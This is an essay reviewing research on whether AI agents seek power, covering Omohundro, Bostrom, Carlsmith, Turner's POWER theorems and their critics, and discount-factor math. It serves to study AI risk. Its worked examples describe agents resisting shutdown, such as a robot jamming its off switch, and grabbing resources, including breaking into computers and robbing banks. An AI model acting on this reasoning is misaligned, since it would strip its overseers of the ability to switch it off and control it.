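# How optimization strength and planning horizon affect whether AI agents seek power

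## Instrumental power-seeking and the two quantities in question

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. For example, a theorem-proving program and an automated shoe seller each do worse if someone switches them off, and each can usually do better with more money or more computers. In AI safety, the thesis supports a worry about power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, including by avoiding shutdown. On this view, power-seeking follows from having a goal at all, so nobody has to program it in.

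But a goal alone doesn't give a system power. The system has to work out that power would help, choose to pursue it, and succeed in getting it. The question is whether every agent with a goal seeks power, or only one that optimizes well and plans far ahead. Optimization strength is how reliably an agent finds and carries out the options that best serve its goal. Planning horizon is how far in the future a consequence can be and still affect the agent's choices. Each term covers several properties, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

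### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) made an early version of the argument. He expects sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. His usual example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot's utility function, a score for possible outcomes, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot would play no more games if someone unplugged it, so plans that prevent unplugging score higher, and the function doesn't penalize hurting the person at the plug. Extra computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing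 banks also score well.

In a 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) applied his claim about AI drives to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" and included all the systems discussed at the conference. His argument extends to weak systems through self-improvement. A system with some ability to model the effects of its actions gains by repairing its own irrationalities, so over time it comes to resemble a rational economic agent. The drives appear at the end of that process, so the argument does not cover a weak system that never rewrites itself or does so badly.

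The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the thesis in the form that most later writers use. He argues that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, enhancing one's cognition, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

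Bostrom is more explicit than Omohundro about both quantities. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He holds that agents with more of this skill are more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons, so he mostly discusses a hypothetical superintelligence. As for planning horizon, his argument for self-preservation starts from a final goal that "extends some way into the future". He also allows that an agent that can't easily gather or use resources may find them not worth the effort, and that an agent that heavily discounts later benefits may have no reason to develop a new technology.

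Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's formulation conflates two claims, that certain things would help with many goals and that many agents will pursue those things. Thorstad denies that the second follows from the first. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The inference can also fail because of limited optimization strength or a short planning horizon. An agent with no scruples may still never rob the bank, because its search for plans never produced the idea or because the money would arrive after the last date its goal covers.

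The size of that gap matters for estimating the risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated its probability at roughly 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. The fourth step is that some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he deliberately sets his low enough to include systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers. His probability for the fourth step therefore has to cover moderately capable systems as well as superhuman ones. If the first AI able to do great harm is only moderately capable, an argument about perfect optimizers is little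 help in estimating how often it would seek power.

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith expects many somewhat weaker AIs to exist before the first superintelligent one. He hopes that people can use the weaker AIs to guard against it by having them harden computer security, test monitoring systems, and take part in oversight. This depends a good deal on the weaker AIs not seeking power themselves.

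### A robot and its off switch

The usual mathematical setting for these questions is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action) and rewards (numerical scores for what happens). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes expected reward.

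Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for every step in which it sorts a parcel and 0 otherwise. It has one step left before an operator switches it off. If it accepts shutdown, it sorts the parcel in hand, earns 1, and then stays off forever at a reward of 0. If it resists, it spends the step jamming the switch, earns 0 for that step, and sorts parcels in every step afterwards.

Which action is better depends on the discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 to 1 by which the weight of a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. A reward three steps away counts γ³ times its face value. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

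- accept: 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 1
- resist: 0 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

Resisting is the better choice when γ is above ½. It is worth 9 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.43 at γ = 0.3, while not resisting is worth 1 either way. The robot's skill and reward are the same in both cases. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of the planning horizon. This horizon is ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99.

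Whether an agent accepts being switched off also depends on its reward. A robot rewarded for saving electricity would have good reason to accept. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) therefore fix only the states, actions and transitions, and ask for what share of possible reward functions a given action is optimal. Using a measure of states that they call POWER, they prove that in many environments with an off switch, keeping options open is optimal under most reward functions. They prove this for optimal policies and leave its extension to trained, imperfect systems to later work.

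### Incentive, propensity and ability

The comparison of 9 with 1 describes an incentive. An agent has an incentive to take an action when, in its situation, that action would better serve its goal. The robot has this incentive whether or not it can work out the comparison. Propensity is how often a given system actually takes an action, whatever its incentives, and ability is whether it would succeed if it tried. A robot with a large incentive to jam the switch may never do so, and one with no incentive may jam it because its training data contained robots that did.

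*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) derives an incentive to avoid shutdown from what an agent's goal requires, without assuming anything about how goals are distributed among possible agents. If an agent must keep operating for some further time to attain its goal, shutdown before then lowers how well it attains the goal. Clark acknowledges the limit of this result: "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction." He also separates the incentive from what he calls a regret, where shutdown would set back the agent's goal but no available action against it is worth taking. If the robot's switch is behind a locked steel door, for example, the parcels are still at stake, but the robot can do nothing useful to prevent shutdown.

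*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalizes three versions of instrumental convergence of different strength. It proves that no suitable notion of power ranks every pair of options, so in many situations the thesis predicts nothing about which option an agent will choose. Carlsmith now thinks his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. He argues in his 2025 essay that for an agent to seek power, its best power-seeking option, given the odds of success and the consequences of failure, has to beat its best option that involves no power-seeking. It isn't enough that some part of the agent's motivation favors power.

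The harder problem for testers is telling propensity from ability. A model that doesn't try to avoid shutdown may have no tendency to do so, or may have failed to see how. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, observe that existing evaluations often mix the two when test situations vary in difficulty. They model propensity and capability with different curves. More capability always raises the chance of success on a task, while too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. In one of their examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15, and a model can miss it by being too reckless or too cautious.

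Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote deliberately easy questions to limit the effect of ability on the answers, then shifted the propensities of six families of language models in either direction. They studied four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to make claims about things one does not know. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on tasks not used in the estimate, and propensity and capability together predicted behavior better than either did alone. The result supports the distinction between propensity and capability, but these traits are very different from power-seeking, so it does not show how often models seek power. Interest in measuring propensities is growing. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which extends the method to further traits, cites the EU AI Code of Practice among the sources that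 recommend looking at propensities.

Easy questions do have a drawback when the subject is power. A multiple-choice question about shutdown includes the power-seeking option in its list of answers, so it can show what the model picks when given that option, but not whether the model would have thought of it on its own.

### What "optimizing well" can mean

MDPs most directly capture optimization strength in the sense of choosing well among known options. The robot knows about both actions, which have values of 9 and 1. A strong optimizer nearly always picks the action with value 9, while a weak one relies on noisy estimates and sometimes picks the other.

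An MDP comes with a list of actions, but an agent in the world has to discover its options, and the ability to do so is a second kind of strength. If the robot's planner only considers "sort" and "wait", the robot will accept shutdown however perfectly it chooses between them. More generally, Carlsmith points out that an AI agent's search over plans can miss power-seeking ones, including some it would have preferred had it considered them. To discover such plans, an agent needs a good enough model of the world, which Carlsmith's 2021 report calls strategic awareness. A system has it if it could predict, about as reliably as a person, what would happen if it tried to keep its operators from the off switch, and if it uses that knowledge when making plans.

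The robot must also be able to carry out a long plan without error. Suppose that jamming the switch takes twenty small operations, all within the one step, and that the robot gets each right 95% of the time. It completes all twenty with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying is worth about 0.36 × 9 ≈ 3.2 at γ = 0.9, which is still more than 1. At γ = 0.6, success would be worth only 1.5 and the attempt about 0.54, so the robot has no incentive to try. Errors therefore make the attempt less likely to work and, if the robot knows its own error rate, less worthwhile to make. A robot that overestimates its reliability will try anyway and usually fail visibly. Long plans also require what Carlsmith calls execution coherence, meaning that the agent keeps following the plan instead of dropping it for some other priority.

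### What "planning ahead" can mean

The discount factor γ measures how much weight an agent's goal gives to later outcomes. A low γ penalizes the delay between giving something up for power and benefiting from that power, but it does not by itself make an agent indifferent to power in the distant future. Bostrom works through a version of this for an agent that discounts exponentially and can expand into space only at a slower, polynomial rate. Such an agent need not eventually stop expanding. Far-off resources are worth almost nothing to it today, but the resources needed to launch a probe in the far future are discounted by the same factor, so the launch stays worthwhile if it ever was. Similarly, moving the operator's visit to the warehouse robot a hundred steps into the future multiplies both values by γ¹⁰⁰, which leaves their order unchanged.

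The length of a system's training episodes or tasks is separate from γ. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, often runs in episodes that end and start over. If every episode of the robot's training had stopped after one step, jamming the switch would never have earned it any reward, whatever γ its designers chose. Short episodes make a short-sighted system more likely but don't guarantee one, because what a system learns to aim at can outlast the conditions under which it learned. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a toy agent that needed keys to open boxes during training, when keys were scarce. In tests with plenty of keys, it competently collected far more than it could use, though it had never been rewarded for surplus keys. Carlsmith gives a possible example involving horizons, in which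 a system could acquire an idea of harmlessness that includes minimizing harm in the distant future, even though its designers didn't intend this.

People also use "horizon" for how long a task a system can complete. The evaluation group METR reports a "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with 50% probability. This measures ability and has no direct bearing on γ. It is also in human time rather than the system's own, and a system may finish in an hour what takes a skilled person a day. Speed does affect motive indirectly because, as Carlsmith notes, the horizon an agent needs before power is worth seeking depends on how fast it can gain and use that power. A faster agent can therefore have reason to seek power even if it is less patient.

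### Four systems

Chess engines play far better than any human, yet none has resisted being switched off. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from a European research project, explains why in a reply to Omohundro. A chess program searches a space that its designers defined. More computing power lets it search that space more deeply, but the space contains no actions outside the game, such as threatening the opponent. Carlsmith draws a similar line. By his definition, the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero do plan, but AlphaGo's models of the world don't extend beyond the Go board.

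The post's author goes further and says that a chess program cannot, by definition, step outside its search space. That is true if legal moves are the only actions. But the author concedes that a program with a wider set of actions could be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes. Omohundro's robot has such a set, along with a goal that spans many games. The disagreement is about which systems have the wider set. Even a limited system can learn to control resources within the space it explores. Carlsmith recounts an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek and earned reward only for hiding or for spotting the hiders. Both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps.

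A myopic agent gives little or no weight to consequences after the next step or the current task. The extreme case is a system with γ = 0. Even if such a system knew all about people, power supplies and off switches, and chose without error, in the robot's place it would sort the last parcel and shut down. More intelligence would only make it do so more reliably. Turner and colleagues make a similar observation about a small example: if every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, then at γ = 0 the path that leads to more options is no more likely to be optimal than the path that leads to fewer. All of this depends on the benefits of power arriving late. If seizing a second conveyor belt doubled the parcels sorted in the same step, the myopic robot would seize it.

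A far-sighted but clumsy planner has a goal that concerns the world decades from now, so it has a much larger stake in survival and resources than a short-sighted one, but it overlooks options and loses track of long plans. Carlsmith's remarks about people suggest that such a planner could be dangerous even before it improves. Most people do not devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Similarly, the clumsy planner passes up elaborate plots but takes easy opportunities, such as an unlocked account or an operator who asks whether it would like to stay on. Its propensity to seek power therefore depends heavily on the opportunities around it. Progress is also more worrying in this system than in any other. Ngo and colleagues note that when a system plans with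 a learned model of the world but has the wrong goal, a better model can make matters worse, because the system then plans more competently toward that goal.

The fourth case is a coding agent that takes a job in the morning, works on it for a day, and has no goal beyond delivering it. Carlsmith's 2021 report explicitly allows for systems like this, which plan when given a task but otherwise have no ongoing objectives. The agent is able to carry out a day's work, and its goal ends at delivery. During the day it has ordinary instrumental incentives, because shutdown at noon would spoil the job and more computing power or wider permissions might help. Carlsmith's example of a goal too brief for seeking power is a coding task due in ten minutes, where breaking into other machines might be useful in principle but there may be no time to do it. An agent with a day to work has more time for such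 steps. Once it has delivered the code, shutdown no longer interferes with its goal.

"No goal beyond its task" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, however, unless the task has a definite end. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can count them again, check each one against its specification, and then check the checks. It can use more resources as long as another test has any value and no downside. A coding agent that must be as sure as possible that its program works is in a similar position. The instruction itself may also set a long-term goal. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for AIs that optimize over unbounded time and thinks many useful tasks are short, but he also expects customers to ask for things like growing a company over the next five years. An agent that works on such a request in day-long sessions still has a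 five-year goal.

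## What has been proved about optimal agents

The comparison of 9 with 1 for the warehouse robot uses only one reward function, but a theorem must cover a wide range of goals to support instrumental convergence. The first theorems to do so apply to agents that always find the best available plan. The most widely applicable result on shutdown also requires the agent to be extremely patient.

### Resources in a region the agent ignores

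Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe divided into regions. The agent can act in every region, and some actions need resources while others produce them. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it carries out the plan with the highest utility. They ask what such an agent does to a region, such as one where people live, if it is indifferent to that region's state.

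Their answer depends on what they call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that ties up some resources without using them up and also yields new ones. If the proceeds of a cheap lunch would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with no help from that region, then every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

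In one toy example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a bit for a unit of energy, which ruins the bit, and spend a unit to flip another one. If the agent gives a region no weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If it gives the region weight, it burns the bits there or sets them to 1, leaving at most a single 0, so people who liked the original arrangement lose out in both cases.

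Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the proofs are easy. The main limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the model can't be used to predict when a particular bounded system would find these plans, because practical algorithms rely on heuristics and approximations. The model also has no discounting. Only the final state counts, so the agent will wait as long as necessary to benefit from an investment.

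### Visit distributions and POWER

Turner and colleagues compare actions across many goals in finite MDPs. In these MDPs, the agent always knows which state it is in, and its reward depends only on that state.

Their running example is a small environment with eight states. From the start, the agent can enter a left room, a right room, or an "off" state that it can never leave. It can't return to the start. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through once, and two more states: L1 and L2 on the left, R1 and R2 on the right. The agent can move back and forth between L1 and L2, or between R1 and R2. It can also stay in L1, R1 or R2, but from L2 it has to go back to L1 at the next step.

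A policy's visit distribution lists how many times the agent visits each state, counting a visit t steps from now as γᵗ of a visit. An agent that starts in L1 and stays there makes 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits to L1 and none to any other state. If it instead alternates between L1 and L2, it makes 1/(1 − γ²) discounted visits to L1 and γ/(1 − γ²) to L2. The policy's value is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its discounted visits.

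The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore describes everything the agent can do from there, whatever its goal. The off state has one and L1 has two. R1 has three, because the agent can stay, move to R2 and stay there, or alternate between the two. Alternating is never better than staying in whichever state has the higher reward, so it can be ignored in the theorems.

POWER measures how good these options are on average across goals:

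POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from state s under that reward function, and E is the average over the distribution. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for currently being in s, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front converts the remainder, which would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1, into an average per step. POWER is roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent starting in s would receive after the current step, averaged over randomly drawn goals.

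Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in the off state gets the same reward at every step, which averages 1/2. An agent in R1 can have the higher of two rewards forever, which averages 2/3. L1 comes in between because, if L2 has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only at every other step.

| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
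|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Stay | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| L1 | Stay, or alternate with L2 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| R1 | Stay, or move to R2 and stay | 2/3 | 0.67 |

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a state with more POWER. Which action does so depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal an agent could have were to be switched off, the off state would have the most POWER. To reach general conclusions, Turner and colleagues needed a way to compare actions without relying on one chosen distribution.

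### Orbits and what "most" means

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all versions of it made by swapping which states receive which rewards. Thorstad's example in this environment assigns a reward of 3 to the off state, 2 each to L1 and L2, 1 each to R1 and R2, and 0 elsewhere. A patient agent with this reward function switches itself off. If the off state and R2 exchange rewards, the agent goes right instead, and if the off state and L2 exchange rewards, it goes left.

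Turner and colleagues say an action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another, if every orbit contains at least as many reward functions that strictly favor the first action as strictly favor the second. Reward functions that favor neither action are not counted.

This is weaker than "most" in ordinary English, because a tie is enough. For example, the eight goals that give a reward of 1 to a single state and 0 to all others form one orbit. With γ between 0 and 1, three favor going left, three favor going right, one favors the off state, and the one that rewards the start favors none of these over the others. Left and right tie, but the claim that most reward functions favor right over left still counts as true in this orbit.

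The result also counts every permutation of the reward function equally, however unlikely it is that anyone would build or train an agent with that goal, so it doesn't forecast which goals agents will have. Counting this way avoids having to guess which goals are likely. The result applies even when the reward function is known, but then it describes the other permutations in the orbit and leaves open whether the known one favors power.

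### The counting argument and Proposition 6.9

We can prove without calculation that most reward functions favor right over left. Every plan on the left has a matching plan on the right, found by swapping the two entrances, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2. The right also has a plan with no match on the left, because the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2.

If going left is strictly better under some reward function, exchanging the two rooms' rewards in the same way makes going right strictly better. The right room contains a twin of every plan on the left, so after the exchange, going right is worth at least as much as going left was before, and going left is worth at most as much as going right was before. Repeating the exchange restores the original reward function, so two different reward functions never turn into the same one. Each reward function that favors left therefore has its own partner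 in the same orbit that favors right, so those that favor left can't be a majority of the orbit.

In some orbits, going right is optimal for more reward functions than going left. Suppose γ = 0.9, R2 has a reward of 1, L2 has 0.9, and every other state has 0. Going right is better both before and after the two rewards are exchanged, because staying in R2 for 0.9 at every step yields more than visiting L2 for 1 at every other step.

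Proposition 6.9 is the general version of this argument. If the plans that start with one action include an exact copy of the plans that start with another, then for most reward functions the first action is at least as likely to be optimal. Under a slightly different condition, the first action also tends to lead to more POWER. The proposition holds at every discount factor from 0 to 1, so it covers short-sighted agents as well as patient ones.

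The proposition places a very strict requirement on the environment. The copy has to match step for step, including the timing of each visit and, where outcomes are random, the probabilities. The claim about optimality also requires that the agent can enter the two sets of states only through the two actions under comparison. Even in the small environment, the proposition doesn't settle the choice between a room and the off state. The agent reaches the off state in one step and stays there, but in either room it first has to pass through an entrance, so no plan in the rooms exactly copies switching off.

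### Where very patient agents end up

Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem because it concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future, the limiting case as γ goes to 1. This average depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, so passing through an entrance once makes no difference.

The theorem compares two sets of long-run patterns. It requires that the larger set contain a copy of the smaller one, and that neither set share any states with patterns outside both sets that could be uniquely best for some reward function. Under these conditions, for most reward functions, an optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which an agent can stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, then for most reward functions an optimal agent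 is at least as likely to end up elsewhere as in the first state. If there are two or more others, it is false that for most reward functions the agent is at least as likely to end up in the first state as elsewhere.

The corollary concerns where agents end up, so they can still pass through other states on the way. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in the middle of a room. Under most goals it won't stay in that spot forever, though under many it may cross it. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave, so an agent whose best long-run pattern lies elsewhere has to avoid it. They make the same point about Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but removing its scoring. A player who is about to be eaten can reach thousands of long-run patterns by turning away and only one by carrying on, so most reward functions favor turning away.

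In the small environment, if rewards are drawn uniformly at random and the agent maximizes average reward, going right is optimal for about 47% of reward functions, going left for 29%, and switching off for 24%. Staying on is therefore optimal for about three-quarters of reward functions.

The majority grows with the number of alternatives. *From single choice to successive choices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds on Turner's later, stronger version of the theorem. For agents that maximize average reward, if one action offers n separate copies of what another offers, then at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that aren't indifferent between the two favor the first. The small environment has three states besides the off state where the agent can stay, so the bound is 75%. With a hundred such states, the bound would be 99%.

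The post then considers agents that face several choices in a row. If each choice offers the same off state, repeated opportunities to resist shutdown don't reduce the proportion of goals that favor it. The off state counts only once, because offering shutdown repeatedly doesn't change whether a goal ranks being off above everything else the agent could reach. The proportions do multiply if the agent turns down a different option each time.

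### When more POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues' paper includes a counterexample to the claim that optimal agents generally move toward states with more POWER. Turner tells it as a story in an earlier post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, where he credits Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy with finding the problem and Shah with the story.

A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterward. Trade school has more POWER because it keeps all three careers available. The expected maximum of three uniform random rewards is 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the two careers available through college. But for two-thirds of goals, the student would be happiest in one of the two college careers and has no reason to go to trade school first. Trade school is therefore optimal for only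 a third of goals, even though it has more POWER.

The two measures give different results because POWER averages how much value the agent can get across goals, while the vote counts only which action is better for each goal. Extra options that are excellent for a minority of goals raise the average, even if the action leading to them is worse for most goals. Turner wrote that the example ruled out any theorem that agents simply seek the future states with the most power, and he softened his earlier claims.

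The disagreement disappears at an irreversible fork, where each choice rules out everything the other leads to. If the patterns on one side of the fork include a copy of those on the other, the larger side tends to have more POWER and to be optimal for an agent that maximizes average reward. Shutdown is such a fork. Acquiring money or computers often isn't, because an agent that declines them today may be able to get them next week, and acquiring them may be a detour.

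### Technical objections

Suppose a one-way street has five parking spaces in a row. A car can stay in any space forever or drive on, and the last space is the off state. Staying in the first space keeps all five available, so it has the most POWER. But for four out of five random goals, the best space is farther along, so a patient agent drives on and gives up options. Theorem 6.13 doesn't rank the two actions here because they don't form a fork, as the car can reach the later spaces whether it waits or moves. Corollary 6.14 still holds, and for four out of five goals the car stops before the last space and avoids shutdown.

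The optimality part of Proposition 6.9 also does not cover actions that an agent can undo. This limitation matters less for patient agents, because a choice they can reverse at once has little effect on their POWER. If two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

Randomness is a more serious difficulty. In the comments under *From single choice to successive choices*, a critic called Ofer argues that the theorems almost never apply when outcomes are random. Suppose one action kills the agent with probability 0.7515746, and no outcome of the other action has exactly that probability. Swapping states can't change a probability, so the second action's outcomes contain no exact copy of the first's, and the theorems don't apply. Ofer adds that they fit Pac-Man only because the ghosts never move at random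 when they can kill the player.

Turner replied that the theorems should almost hold in environments that are almost symmetric. If rewards are uniformly random, a small change in the visit distributions should only slightly change the share of goals that favor an action. That seems right when a large majority of goals favor the action, because a slightly unreliable off switch would change the favored action only for goals under which the options were almost equally good. But Turner offered this as a quick sketch, and the paper leaves "almost similar" sets to future work. Few real situations are exactly symmetric, so applying the theorems to most of them relies on this unproved step.

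Giving every permutation equal weight is harder to defend. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They respond that it may still be hard to find a version of the goal that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad shows that the count is sensitive to how we describe the environment. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it. In the small environment, replacing the off state with ten connected states, each of which the agent can stay in, raises the share of random goals that favor giving up both rooms from 24% to 76%.

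Thorstad thinks a defender of the theorems can respond in two ways. The defender can accept the result, but then designers can easily fix the problem by building a Dreamland and telling the agent about it. Or the defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so they amount to a single state. This reply seems reasonable, as Thorstad says, but it gives up the assumption that rewards are equally likely to fall on any state. The same doubt then applies to the many states outside the off state, since an agent with a real goal might also value those nearly equally. Thorstad also objects more broadly that we can learn little about how an actual agent will behave from counts over permutations.

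The theorems don't show whether seeking POWER harms other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they haven't proved this and say they don't yet understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others. Turner (2022) goes much further in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, predicting from his reading of the mathematics, but without a proof, that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

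Finally, the proofs assume that the agent is optimal. The 2021 paper warns that many real tasks are only partially observable and that "learned policies are rarely optimal". Turner et al. state that they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power, though they expect the main conclusions to generalize. The counting argument compares the best plan in one room with the best plan in the other, so it relies at every step on an agent that never overlooks an option or misjudges its value. An agent that can't find the best plan in the right-hand room may do better in the left-hand one. In a follow-up paper, Turner and Tadepalli derive similar tendencies without assuming optimality. They rely on a weaker property, retargetability, which means that changing a decision procedure's goal parameter changes the outcomes it brings about.

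## How far ahead an agent must look before power is worth seeking

Even an agent that always finds its best plan may have no reason to seek power if the benefits arrive too late. How patient it must be for power to be worth seeking depends on how long the benefits take to arrive, how large they are, and what the agent gives up while waiting.

### Looking one step ahead

Turner and colleagues observe that an agent with γ = 0, which considers only the next state's reward, has no tendency to favor the path with more options if rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. In the small environment with two rooms and an off state, each of the three possible next states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going left, going right and switching off are each optimal for a third of goals.

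This agent still stays on for two-thirds of goals, but only because two of the three states it can move to next are room entrances. Adding a hundred states to each room would not change that share, but adding a second off state next to the start would lower it to half.

A slightly different environment shows what happens as γ rises. Suppose an agent can switch off, or walk down a corridor of m states to a hall with k states, any of which it can occupy forever. It can't stop in the corridor. Every reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and the off state pays its reward at every step. The share of goals for which staying on is optimal is then

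1/2 + γᵐ × (k/(k + 1) − 1/2)

We can derive this by multiplying all values by 1 − γ, which turns them into weighted averages of reward per step. Switching off is then worth a single uniform random number. Staying on is worth an average in which the corridor has total weight 1 − γᵐ and the best state in the hall has weight γᵐ. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 falls below any given value x in that range with probability x, so the share equals the expected value of staying on. The corridor's rewards average 1/2, and the best of k rewards averages k/(k + 1).

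With nine states in the hall, the shares are:

| γ | Planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Corridor of 1 | Corridor of 10 | Corridor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 86% | 64% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 90% | 86% | 65% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 90% | 90% | 86% |

Options within an agent's planning horizon have nearly their full effect on its choice, while options far beyond it have almost none. The effect grows gradually as the horizon lengthens because agents with different goals switch their choice at different values of the discount factor γ.

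Even an impatient agent can respond to options that are very close. In his dissertation, Turner suggests, without proving it, that greedier optimal agents "might tend to accumulate short-term POWER", meaning POWER calculated at a γ near 0, while very patient ones might accumulate long-term POWER. He does prove that if each action has only one possible outcome and rewards are independent and identically distributed, the action that seeks the most POWER at γ = 0 is the one leading to the state with the most possible next states. An agent whose own γ is 0 ignores those next states because they are two steps away. At γ = 0.1, the one-state corridor leads to staying on for 54% of goals, so the tendency exists but is slight. It can also be outweighed. Turner gives an environment and a reward distribution in which, at γ = 0.12, the route through the state with less POWER is optimal about 91% of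 the time.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

Proposition 6.9 holds at every γ because matching visits happen at the same time, so discounting shrinks both by the same factor. At γ = 0, however, the result may be only a tie. Turner and colleagues rule out the opposite majority only for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

Theorem 6.13 does not depend on the rewards an agent receives on the way to where it ends up, but those rewards matter to a discounting agent. Suppose the off state gives a reward of 1 per step, and a room has a state that gives 1.01 per step but an entrance that gives nothing. An agent that maximizes average reward chooses the room. A discounting agent does so only if 1.01 × γ is above 1, which requires a γ above about 0.990, or a horizon longer than about 101 steps.

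For any one goal, though, some γ below 1 is high enough. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proves that every finite MDP has a "Blackwell discount factor" below 1, above which every policy that is optimal with discounting also maximizes average reward. The proof uses the fact that the difference in value between two policies is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Unless this difference is always zero, it equals zero at only finitely many values of γ, and the ranking of the two policies stays the same beyond the last of these. Since a finite MDP has finitely many policies to compare, there is some γ below 1 beyond which none of the rankings change.

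An orbit also contains finitely many reward functions, so their Blackwell discount factors have a maximum. The majorities in Theorem 6.13 hold for discounting agents whose discount factor is above that maximum, if we exclude goals under which two long-run outcomes are exactly equally good. This establishes much of the link between γ = 1 and γ near 1 that Turner and colleagues left to future work.

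No single horizon is long enough for every goal. If the room's best state gave a reward of 1.0001 instead of 1.01, the agent would need a horizon of about 10,000 steps. A general bound must therefore depend on the size of the rewards as well as the number of states. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier bound for deterministic games. If such a game has n states and whole-number rewards between −W and W, a horizon of 8Wn³ steps is always enough for discounted play to maximize average reward. For eight states and rewards up to 10, that is 40,960 steps.

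Blackwell optimality is a stricter standard that requires a policy to stay optimal for every higher γ below 1. With random outcomes, the horizon needed to meet it can grow exponentially, on the order of 2^(n/3). These are worst cases, and most goals need a much shorter horizon. In the 100-state corridor, 86% of goals favor staying on at a horizon of 1,000 steps, compared with 90% in the limit.

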